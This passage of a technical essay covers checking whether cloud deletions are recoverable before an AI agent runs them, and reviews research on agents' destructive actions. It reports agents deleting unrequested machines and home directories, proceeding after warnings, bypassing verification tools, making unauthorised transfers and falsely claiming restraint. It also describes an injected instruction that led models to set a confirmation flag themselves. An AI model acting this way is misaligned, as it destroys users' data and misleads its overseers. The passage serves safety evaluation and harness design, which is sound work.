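| Unknown | the agent confirmed no usable copy, and some answer is missing | asks someone who can find out |

An agent can classify a deletion as "recoverable" once it confirms that one safeguard covers the call, even if other reads failed. It can classify the deletion as "not recoverable" only if it has successfully checked every safeguard and none covers the call. For example, an agent may lack permission to list a database's automated backups but find a manual snapshot from this morning. The database is then recoverable as it stood this morning. If there are no manual snapshots and the agent still can't list the backups, the result is unknown, because a failed read never counts as evidence of a safeguard, however likely it is that the backups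 exist.

"Demonstrably" also applies to the deadline for recovering the file. If versioning is on but the agent can't read the lifecycle rules, the file will survive the deletion, but the agent can't tell for how long, so the result of the check is unknown.

When one call removes several items, the whole call gets the result of its least protected item, and "not recoverable" is the worst result. A folder of 500 files counts as not recoverable if S3 will permanently erase even one of them.

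"Not recoverable" describes only the copies the agent could look for. The owner may have a copy on a laptop, which is another reason to ask before deleting.

### One clean-up task, four resources

Suppose a company has retired its reporting system, and on Wednesday 7 October 2026 an employee asks an agent to delete what is left of it. The agent gets the AWS account number, 111122223333, from the project's deployment settings. The names and API responses in this example are invented, and the responses are shortened.

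**A file in a versioned S3 bucket.** The agent plans a plain delete of `full-2025.csv`, without a version ID. It adds the bucket's name and the expected owner to each of these calls:

```
aws s3api get-bucket-versioning
    Status: Enabled
aws s3api get-object-lock-configuration
    error: ObjectLockConfigurationNotFoundError
aws s3api list-object-versions --prefix full-2025.csv
    Key: full-2025.csv   IsLatest: true
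    VersionId: 7xQm...   ETag: "9b2c..."
aws s3api get-bucket-lifecycle-configuration
    Status: Enabled   Prefix: ""   NoncurrentDays: 3
```

No lock will block the deletion, and versioning will keep the content. If the agent deletes the file at 09:30 UTC, three days later is 09:30 on Saturday, which rounds up to midnight. The agent's role lacks `s3:GetObjectVersion`, but the platform team has it. The file is therefore **recoverable until 00:00 UTC on Sunday 11 October, by the platform team**. If that team doesn't work weekends, its last practical chance to restore the file is Friday afternoon, and the agent should mention this.

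If the employee had asked the agent to delete the whole bucket, the result would have been "not recoverable", because the agent would first have to erase every version in it.

The employee wants to delete a whole Google Cloud Storage bucket that has its soft delete retention set to 0, so the agent plans to run `gcloud storage rm --recursive gs://harbour-scratch`.

```
gcloud storage buckets list --project=harbour-reporting
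    harbour-scratch
gcloud storage buckets describe gs://harbour-scratch
    metageneration: 6
    soft_delete_policy: retentionDurationSeconds: '0'
    (no versioning_enabled, no retention_policy)
gcloud storage objects list gs://harbour-scratch
    2,140 objects, no holds or retention settings
```

All the reads succeeded and nothing keeps a copy, so the result is **not recoverable**. According to Google Cloud, a request to delete a bucket fails while it contains live or noncurrent objects, so the command has to erase the files first. If someone interrupts it halfway, the bucket will remain with many of its files deleted.

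The agent can offer to turn on a seven-day soft-delete window, wait for the change to take effect and run the procedure again. The result would then be "recoverable", provided that someone suitable can restore the bucket. Google Cloud requires the `storage.buckets.restore` permission at the project level or above, so a colleague who has it only on the bucket couldn't restore it.

**An RDS database with protection off.** An old clean-up script contains the call `aws rds delete-db-instance --skip-final-snapshot`, and the agent plans to reuse it for the database `harbour-reports`. It checks the region where the database runs:

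```
aws rds describe-db-instances
    DBInstanceIdentifier: harbour-reports
    DbiResourceId: db-H4RB...
    DBInstanceStatus: available
    DeletionProtection: false
    BackupRetentionPeriod: 7
    ReadReplicaDBInstanceIdentifiers: []
aws rds describe-db-snapshots --snapshot-type manual
    DBSnapshots: []
```

A search for replicated backups in the company's only other AWS region also returns an empty list. If the script makes its call, the database is **not recoverable**. The call leaves `DeleteAutomatedBackups` at its default, so RDS will remove the seven days of backups along with the database.

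Here the agent can change the result by requesting a final snapshot and retained backups in the deletion call. A manual snapshot taken beforehand is better evidence because it already exists when the agent checks. Once its status is `available`, the result is **recoverable with no fixed deadline, by anyone with permission to restore the snapshot**, as long as nobody deletes the snapshot.

**A bucket that the agent may not read.** The agent's role lets it delete `old-rates.csv` from the S3 bucket `harbour-partners`, but the checks fail:

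```
aws s3api get-bucket-versioning --bucket harbour-partners \
  --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
    error: AccessDenied
aws s3api get-bucket-versioning --bucket harbour-partners
    error: AccessDenied
aws s3api list-object-versions --bucket harbour-partners
    error: AccessDenied
```

The result is **unknown**. The company's other S3 bucket has versioning on, but that is no evidence about this one. The agent leaves the file in place and asks an administrator to read the settings or grant it `s3:GetBucketVersioning`, `s3:GetLifecycleConfiguration` and `s3:ListBucketVersions`. Meanwhile, it can deal with the other three resources, since each needs its own call.

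### The record for a human

For each deletion, the agent should leave a short record that a colleague can use without repeating the investigation. For the S3 file, it might be:

```
target:      s3://harbour-exports/full-2025.csv
owner:       account 111122223333 (from deployment settings)
call:        plain delete, no version ID, if-match "9b2c..."
answers:     versioning Enabled; no object lock;
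             noncurrent versions expire after 3 days
read at:     2026-10-07 09:12 UTC, again at 09:29 UTC
result:      recoverable
deadline:    2026-10-11 00:00 UTC
restorer:    platform team (agent lacks s3:GetObjectVersion)
deleted at:  2026-10-07 09:30 UTC
marker ID:   3HL4...
```

The agent should fill in every field up to and including `restorer` before it sends the delete call, since its session may end unexpectedly afterwards. It should also keep the record where the deletion can't remove it. The time of reading lets a colleague judge whether a setting may have changed since. For the bucket with denied reads, `answers` should contain the error code and `deadline` should be "unknown", because a blank could be mistaken for "no deadline".

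### The gap between reading and deleting

Someone can change a setting or a file between the agent's last read and the deletion. Repeating the reads that the decision depends on just before deleting shortens that gap to a few seconds but can't close it. A fresh read may also be out of date. AWS warns that an EC2 command sent immediately after another may not yet reflect the earlier one's changes.

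Some providers let a delete request carry a condition, which they check when the request arrives. The `if-match` value in the S3 record is one such condition, and S3 returns `412 Precondition Failed` if it doesn't match. AWS's *How to perform conditional deletes* notes that a caller needs both `s3:GetObject` and `s3:DeleteObject` to make a delete conditional on an ETag. The condition applies only to the current version of a file, so it doesn't protect old versions that an agent erases by ID.

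An owner doesn't have to rely on the agent to include the condition, because a bucket policy can use the `s3:if-match` condition key to require it on every delete request (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets*, 2025).

A condition on the file doesn't check the bucket's settings, so if an administrator suspended versioning at 09:29:30, the delete at 09:30 would still go through. The content would survive anyway, because the file has a real version ID. Shortening the lifecycle rule would do more harm, because S3 applies lifecycle rules to versions already in the bucket. Cutting it from three days to one, even after the deletion, would bring the deadline forward to midnight at the start of Friday. Google's soft-delete deadline doesn't move in this way.

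Conditions also protect against delayed delete requests. Google Cloud's *Request preconditions* describes a delete request that is delayed in the network. The caller tries again, the second request succeeds, and a minute later the caller uploads a new file under the same name. The delayed request then arrives and deletes the new file, and the caller never learns of it. Agents are exposed to this because their tools often retry automatically after a timeout. Reading the file's generation number first and putting it in `ifGenerationMatch` prevents a delayed request from deleting a different generation.

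An agent must not put the number in Google Cloud's `generation` parameter by mistake, because a delete that names a generation bypasses versioning.

Google accepts an `ifMetagenerationMatch` condition on a request to delete a whole bucket. The metageneration is a number that rises whenever someone changes the bucket's metadata, including its settings. If the agent sends the value 6 from the example, the deletion fails if anyone has changed the metadata since the check. But the condition applies only to the final request, which the agent sends after it has already erased the files.

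RDS offers even less, because the parameters that AWS lists for DeleteDBInstance include no condition of this kind. The agent can only read the database's details again and compare the `DbiResourceId`, in case someone has replaced the database with another of the same name. But it can rely on an existing snapshot instead of settings that may change, since the snapshot will still be there if an administrator shortens the backup period a second before the deletion.

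### What dry runs and plans show

A dry run tests a command without carrying it out, and what it tests varies by service. AWS's *dryRun* documentation describes the EC2 version as only a permission check. An agent that runs `terminate-instances --dry-run` gets the error `DryRunOperation` if it has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if it doesn't. Getting `DryRunOperation` isn't evidence that termination protection is off or that any disk will survive.

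AWS's key management service has a dry run for only some operations, and it also checks whether the parameters are written correctly. AWS added a dry run to Kinesis Data Streams, a service for moving live data, on 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026). DeleteDBInstance has no dry-run parameter.

`aws s3 rm --dryrun` displays the operations that the command would perform, which makes it a good check on step 3. With `--recursive`, an agent can see that its prefix also matches a folder nobody meant to delete. But the list is the same whether or not the bucket has versioning on, so it can't show what the owner could recover.

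A Terraform plan shows more, because by default Terraform reads the existing resources before comparing them with the configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the `-refresh=false` option skips this step and can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. An agent might add that option to save time or to get past a denied read.

Terraform makes a speculative plan unless the caller saves it to a file. If someone approves a speculative plan and the agent then runs `terraform destroy`, Terraform makes a new plan, which may contain other deletions. Saving the plan avoids this:

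```
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan
terraform apply cleanup.tfplan
```

HashiCorp says that Terraform performs only the changes in the saved plan. It doesn't prompt for approval before applying them, so the user has to review the plan between running `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. The plan file can contain passwords in plain text, so the agent shouldn't attach it to the record.

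The plan covers only what Terraform manages. It can show that Terraform will delete a database and that `skip_final_snapshot` is true, but not whether somebody took a manual snapshot last week. An agent still has to query AWS to find that out.

### Checking a million files

Most of the procedure's checks apply to a whole bucket, so an agent doesn't need to repeat them for each file in a bulk deletion. To delete a million files from an S3 bucket with versioning on and no object lock, the agent needs one call each for versioning, lifecycle rules and the lock configuration. Listing the files takes another 1,000 calls, at 1,000 entries a call, if each file has a single version. S3 also accepts up to 1,000 deletions in one DeleteObjects request, and each entry can include the ETag from the listing. The checks therefore roughly double the number of requests.

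An object lock applies to a single version, so the agent needs to make a HeadObject call for every file. At 200 calls a second, checking a million files takes about 83 minutes. If the agent finishes all the checks before it starts deleting, some results will be over an hour old when it acts on them. Checking and deleting in batches of 1,000 keeps the results recent and limits the damage if the target is wrong.

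DeleteObjects returns a success code even if S3 rejected some of the deletions. According to AWS, the response body lists each file under `Deleted` or `Error`, so the agent has to read it before reporting how many files are gone.

A bulk deletion that runs past midnight UTC also has more than one deadline, because S3 keeps the files deleted after midnight a day longer than the others. The agent should report the earlier deadline for all of them.

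### Why a backup needs a test restore

Read calls can show that a snapshot exists and has the status `available`, but not that the owner will be able to use it. AWS's *REL09-BP04 Perform periodic recovery of the data to verify backup integrity* lists common mistakes that include assuming a backup exists and assuming it works. It also warns against restoring a backup without querying any of the data, and against assuming that the restore will be fast enough or the data recent enough.

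To test a restore of the reporting database, the agent could create a second database from the new snapshot, count the rows in the largest table, find the newest entry and compare both results with the original. It would delete the original only after that comparison. Grigorev's nightly test restore takes 20 to 30 minutes, and its query only counts the rows in one table. A count confirms that the table exists and is readable, but it wouldn't reveal that a faulty import had overwritten the values, so it is worth comparing a few known records too.

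AWS Backup, a service that manages backups across AWS, can run such tests on a schedule. AWS's *Restore testing* explains that the owner can choose particular backups or have the service pick them at random, and that the service measures how long each restore takes. The service doesn't inspect the restored data unless the owner adds a check. AWS's *Restore testing validation* describes this check as an optional step that starts once the restore has the status `COMPLETED`, so that status doesn't show that the data was checked.

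A test that takes half an hour and requires paying for a second database is reasonable for the last copy of a company's records, but not for every file in a clean-up. For the S3 file, someone with the right permission can download the old version shortly after the deletion and compare its size with the original's. The record should include the date and outcome of whichever test the agent uses, or a note that nobody has tested the copy.

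A test restore also leaves a second database to remove, with the same contents as the first and probably a similar name. The agent should run the procedure before deleting that database too.

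## Whether agents make these checks, and how they could be trained to

OpenAI and several research groups have tested how agents handle destructive actions. Their tests measure habits related to checking before deletion, such as leaving other people's work alone and stopping when something looks wrong, but none scores whether an agent reads a retention setting first. On that evidence, an agent left to itself will probably often skip the check, and may go ahead even when the result shows it should stop.

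### Training agents not to destroy a user's work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one attempt to fix the problem through training. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made during the models' work. It therefore had a second model play the user during training and make conflicting edits. The agent earned a reward if it finished its run without reverting them.

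The dangers OpenAI lists are mostly local. For example, a request to "clean the folder" can lead to `rm -rf`, and a request to "reset the branch" can lead to `git reset --hard`. The right action in OpenAI's training is also always to leave the user's edits in place. In a cloud account, the right action depends on a setting, so an agent could do very well at OpenAI's task without learning to check that setting.

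Codex also runs with network access off by default. This probably protects cloud resources better than the training does, because the agent can't reach a provider's API. But someone who wants Codex to manage an AWS account has to turn network access on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for a test of the same behaviour. The test plants user changes and data where an agent is likely to overwrite them. One score counts only whether the agent avoided doing so, and the other also requires it to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest:

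| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of test runs, Sol overwrote something in about one run in six, and in roughly another 39% it left the data alone but got the task wrong. The test is built to provoke overwriting, so one in six isn't the rate in ordinary use. The second score is more useful because an agent can avoid damage by failing to do the job.

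OpenAI had evaluated and deployed its earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. That may be why Sol is slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting, though the two models also differ in other ways.

OpenAI also trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which a developer can write. On a test of general confirmations during computer use, Sol scored 0.93 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.94. A developer's policy could require confirmation for deletions from unversioned buckets. These scores don't show how well a model would follow that policy, because it would first have to find out whether the bucket was versioned.

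### Machines the user hadn't named

In separate tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it describes the absolute rates as low.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts a case from the GPT-5.6 system card. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted coding workspaces. The user objected, but by then some uncommitted work may have been lost.

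An agent following the eight-step procedure would have stopped at step 1 with the result "unknown", because no read call found the machines the user had named. Checking the backups of the three substitute machines wouldn't have helped much. Even if the machines had been fully recoverable, nobody had asked for their deletion, and stopping them still interrupted whatever they were doing.

GPT-5.6 also deleted some users' home directories. According to The Decoder, this happened in a handful of cases where the user had given the model full access to the computer without a sandbox (a restricted area for running commands). The model tried to set up a temporary directory by overwriting `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, and accidentally deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called it an honest mistake and began steering users towards safer permission modes.

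The agent apparently didn't know that its command would delete the directory, so a habit of checking before each deletion wouldn't have prevented this. A sandbox could have, because it limits what a command can reach regardless of what the agent thinks the command will do.

OpenAI's own assessment found that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. A model can lose less data by being more cautious in general, so this result doesn't show that Astra checks data protection settings before it deletes.

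### Seeing the warning and going ahead

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but in one a single change makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, a tool the agent needs may fail, or two records may contradict each other. The agent passes the pair only if it does the unchanged task and refuses or asks for clarification on the changed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

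The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act but only 59.1% of those in which they should stop. Each model tried each task once. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

In some tasks, the warning appears only while the agent is working, much as a suspended versioning status does. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Giving an agent permission to read a setting therefore doesn't ensure that it will act on what it reads.

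Some models also carried on after noticing that a check was impossible. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using a different one. A cloud agent that behaved like this would note that AWS had denied its versioning query and delete the file anyway.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action or produced the result and then claimed to have held back. If an agent made that claim after deleting a file, the retention window could expire before the owner noticed, because they would have no reason to look for the missing file. The provider's log of API calls is better evidence of what happened than the agent's final message.

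The models also took no more care when an action would change something. They refused in 63% of the tasks that involved a change and 62% of those that only asked for information.

These problems will not necessarily disappear as models improve. Liu and colleagues found that a model's ability to finish a task is a poor predictor of its ability to stop. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. The researchers conclude that models need separate training in restraint.

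Their environments contain 246 tools that only look things up, so an agent can investigate before it acts. But the score depends on whether the agent took the critical action and on what it finally told the user, so an agent that guessed correctly would score as well as one that had checked.

### Almost 17,000 Azure tools

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a real cloud, Azure, using 16,837 tools built from the operations in its API. Its ten simple tasks included deleting a particular resource, and its seven harder ones included repairing a broken application. The tools cover Azure's full functionality, so an agent should have been able to read locks and retention settings before deleting anything.

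GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the simple tasks and one of the harder ones. During the tests, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake, an action Esfandiarpoor and colleagues describe as irreversible. The score counts only successful completion, so in a task to delete a resource, an agent would get the same mark whether or not it checked the locks first.

The set-up also suggests why an agent might not check even when it could. No current model can take in the descriptions of 18,000 tools at once (some are for other services), so the agent has to search for the ones it needs. A search for a way to delete a storage account may not bring up the tool that lists its locks, and the agent has to think of checking for locks before it can search for that tool. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give a similar example, in which backing up a storage account requires role-assignment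 tools whose descriptions share few words with the task.

On the harder tasks, the agents often assumed the most common cause of a fault without verifying it and didn't test whether their fix had worked. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Still, the results on the simple tasks show that an agent can be good at finding and calling a delete operation without being good at investigating the account it is deleting from.

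### A training environment in which the settings matter

A model could learn to make these checks by practicing on tasks where the right decision depends on what it finds. The design proposed below combines the paired tasks of AGENTABSTAIN with a simulated user like OpenAI's.

The environment would be a simulated cloud account that accepts the same commands as a real one. Suppose the request is always to delete `report.csv` from a bucket, and only the account behind it changes:

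| What the account contains | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| versioning on, no lifecycle rule | delete the file, and report that the old version has no fixed deadline |
| versioning on, old versions expire after one day | delete it, and report the exact deadline |
| versioning suspended, and the file's version ID is `null` | ask for explicit approval |
| versioning never set | ask for explicit approval |
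| versioning query returns `AccessDenied` | ask someone who can read the setting |
| versioning on, but someone cuts the expiry period from 30 days to one after the agent's first read | read again, and report the shorter deadline |

Only the bucket's settings should reveal whether it is protected. If every unprotected bucket had `test` in its name, the agent would learn to check the name instead. Other requests could cover the rest of the four results. For example, one could ask the agent to delete a server that has deletion protection on, and the agent should stop without turning the protection off.

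The reward should depend on the agent's decision about whether to delete, because an agent rewarded for each read call could learn to make the calls and ignore the results. This makes reading worthwhile, since only the results distinguish one account from another.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for a right decision, loses 5 for erasing a file for good without approval, and loses 0.2 for an unnecessary question. The read calls cost 0.02 in total. Leaving out the denied reads, the average reward per task would be:

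| What the agent does | Half the accounts unprotected | One account in 20 unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | −2.00 | 0.70 |
| Always asks | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Reads first, then decides correctly | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reading the settings before deleting earns the most reward in both cases. But when only one account in 20 is unprotected, an agent that always deletes already earns most of the available reward, so training would only weakly encourage it to read first. It would be better to train on roughly equal numbers of protected and unprotected accounts, even if most real accounts turn out to be protected.

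A simulator can also grade the deadline. It has its own clock, so it can jump to just before the time that the agent reported and attempt the restore with the permissions of whoever the agent named. If the restore fails, the agent got either the deadline or the person wrong. (An agent could pass by always reporting a deadline that is much too early, so the simulator should compare the reported time with the true one as well.)

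When the agent asks about an unprotected file, the simulated user should sometimes approve the deletion, and the agent should lose points if it doesn't then delete the file. Otherwise it may learn never to delete unprotected data, which would make it useless for a good deal of ordinary work.

Some tasks could deny the agent permission to read a setting and leave a more powerful token, like the one in the PocketOS deletion, in a nearby file. Using that token should count as a failure, even if the agent then reads the setting and interprets it correctly.

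### What such training could get wrong

The most likely bad result is an agent that asks too many questions. A user who gets a question about every file may stop reading them. Scoring tasks in pairs helps, because the agent also loses marks for stopping without a reason. In AGENTABSTAIN, Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks where it should stop (79.0%) than on tasks where it should act (76.5%), so models can also err by stopping when they should act.

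The agent may also learn one provider's rules and apply them everywhere. After someone turns versioning off, S3 still keeps some deleted files that Google Cloud would erase, so an agent trained only on S3 could lose data on Google Cloud. Training should therefore include several providers and leave one out for testing. The test provider could be fictional, with its own documentation, so that the agent has to read the rules instead of recalling them.

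The simulator will contain mistakes. For example, AWS's pages contradict each other on what happens to an RDS database's automated backups, so the designer has to pick an interpretation, and the agent will learn that one. Comparing the simulator with real accounts would catch some of these errors, though testing a seven-day window this way takes seven days. The comparison needn't cost much, since Esfandiarpoor and colleagues spent less than $1 of Azure credit while developing their tasks, which they set up and removed with Terraform.

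An agent trained to make these checks may learn to treat "recoverable" as "harmless", although a deletion can break an application immediately. Some training tasks should therefore include a recoverable file that the user didn't ask to delete, which the agent should leave alone.

### Rules that look only at the command

A program can also stop dangerous deletions without any information about the account. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests this approach for a product that Beno's company is developing. Before an agent's command runs, a small, fast model estimates whether the command matches each rule in a list. Ordinary code then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user.

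The rule blocks permanent deletion by default, and its examples include `aws s3 rm` and `terraform destroy`. One version of the rule applies even when an earlier backup exists. Classifying `aws s3 rm` as permanent deletion is often wrong, since the plain command only adds delete markers in a versioned bucket.

As a precaution, it has advantages over a live check. It needs no cloud permissions, so it works where AWS denies every read, and it doesn't depend on a setting that someone may change a second later. It is also quick. Jev 1.14, one of the models Beno tested, typically answered in 120 milliseconds. It detected 98.2% of rule violations in a set of synthetic commands and interrupted 4.8% of the 252 harmless ones. With only a one-sentence definition of each rule, it had detected 89.3% of the violations and interrupted 30.6% of the harmless commands, so most of the benefit came from spelling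 out what each rule covers.

The 4.8% figure excludes the interruptions that a live check could prevent. Under Beno's rule, `aws s3 rm` counts as permanent deletion whatever the bucket's settings, so stopping it in a versioned bucket counts as a correct detection. A team that regularly deletes files from versioned buckets would be interrupted much more often than that figure suggests, and could reasonably consider most of those interruptions unnecessary.

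A rule like this also gives the user little information to base a decision on, because it produces the same warning for a file that S3 will keep for 30 days and one that it will erase at once. At DataTalks.Club, the owner knew the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and let it. He might have answered differently if the agent had mentioned a production database with deletion protection off and no manual snapshot.

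Some commands delete data without looking like deletions, such as a `modify-db-instance` call that removes a database's automated backups. A broader rule might catch this call, such as Beno's rule on changing production systems, which prompts the user by default, but broader rules also catch more harmless work.

### Asking a person, or a reviewer

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before every call that might be destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. By default, 32 of them had no approval step. When the researchers paired the 25 applications among them with a sample of destructive tools, 60.7% of the pairs let the tool run without anyone's approval.

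If every application asked about each tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. However, among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Yao and colleagues also tested a deletion tool that ran only if the request included `confirm=true`. They added an instruction to the text that the agent read, telling it to delete a second note but not mentioning the flag. In 127 of 169 attempts to follow this instruction, the model supplied the flag itself and the deletion went through. If a cloud tool required `settings_checked=true`, the model would probably supply that flag too without checking the settings. If the check matters, the program that runs the tool should make the read calls itself.

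*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based on whether an action can be undone. L3M is a harness, the program around a model that carries out its requests. The agent doesn't need approval to read files or to make edits that the harness has recorded and can reverse. An action that the harness can't undo goes to review, unless a permission token already limits what the action can reach. In the review, the agent discusses the action with a second model, and if neither finds a reversible way to do the same job, a person decides. A mathematical proof shows that, under the harness's default settings, such an action can't skip the review.

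L3M's records cover the agent's own files but not a bucket at a cloud provider, so it would presumably treat a cloud deletion as irreversible and send it to review, even if S3 would have kept the file for a month. The review takes some time, but the agent doesn't need to know how S3 works, and misreading a setting can't cause it to skip the review.

The reviewing model has no tools, so it can't query the bucket and must rely on what the agent or the harness supplies. The exception for limited tokens could also be a problem, because confining an agent to one bucket doesn't make its deletions there recoverable. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be limited in advance and still be impossible to undo.

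### Keeping everything for a while

A provider can also make the check less important by keeping deleted data for a set period. Google Cloud's soft delete does this by default for new buckets, and Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. This protects the owner when an agent never checks, misreads the answer, or doesn't realise that it is deleting anything. A live check by the agent can't help in that last case.

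The drawbacks fall mostly on the owner, who pays for the storage. An owner with a legal duty to erase a customer's data also has to wait for the retention window to end or find another way to erase it. Soft delete doesn't cover every deletion, so to tell the user anything useful, an agent on a platform that has it must still check whether the window covers its call and when the window ends.

The approaches work better together. A command rule could flag likely deletions, and harness code could then make the read calls and add the results to the question shown to the user. If the reads confirm that the data will survive and the user asked for the deletion, the harness could let the command through without asking. If a read is denied, the harness would still ask the user. Because the harness makes the checks, the model wouldn't need special training to make them and couldn't skip them.

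Someone would have to write those checks for every kind of deletion, though, and update them whenever a provider changes its rules. That is manageable for S3 buckets and RDS databases, but much less so for all of Azure's operations. Training matters most for deletions that have no written check, where the agent has to work out from the documentation what to query and how to interpret the result.
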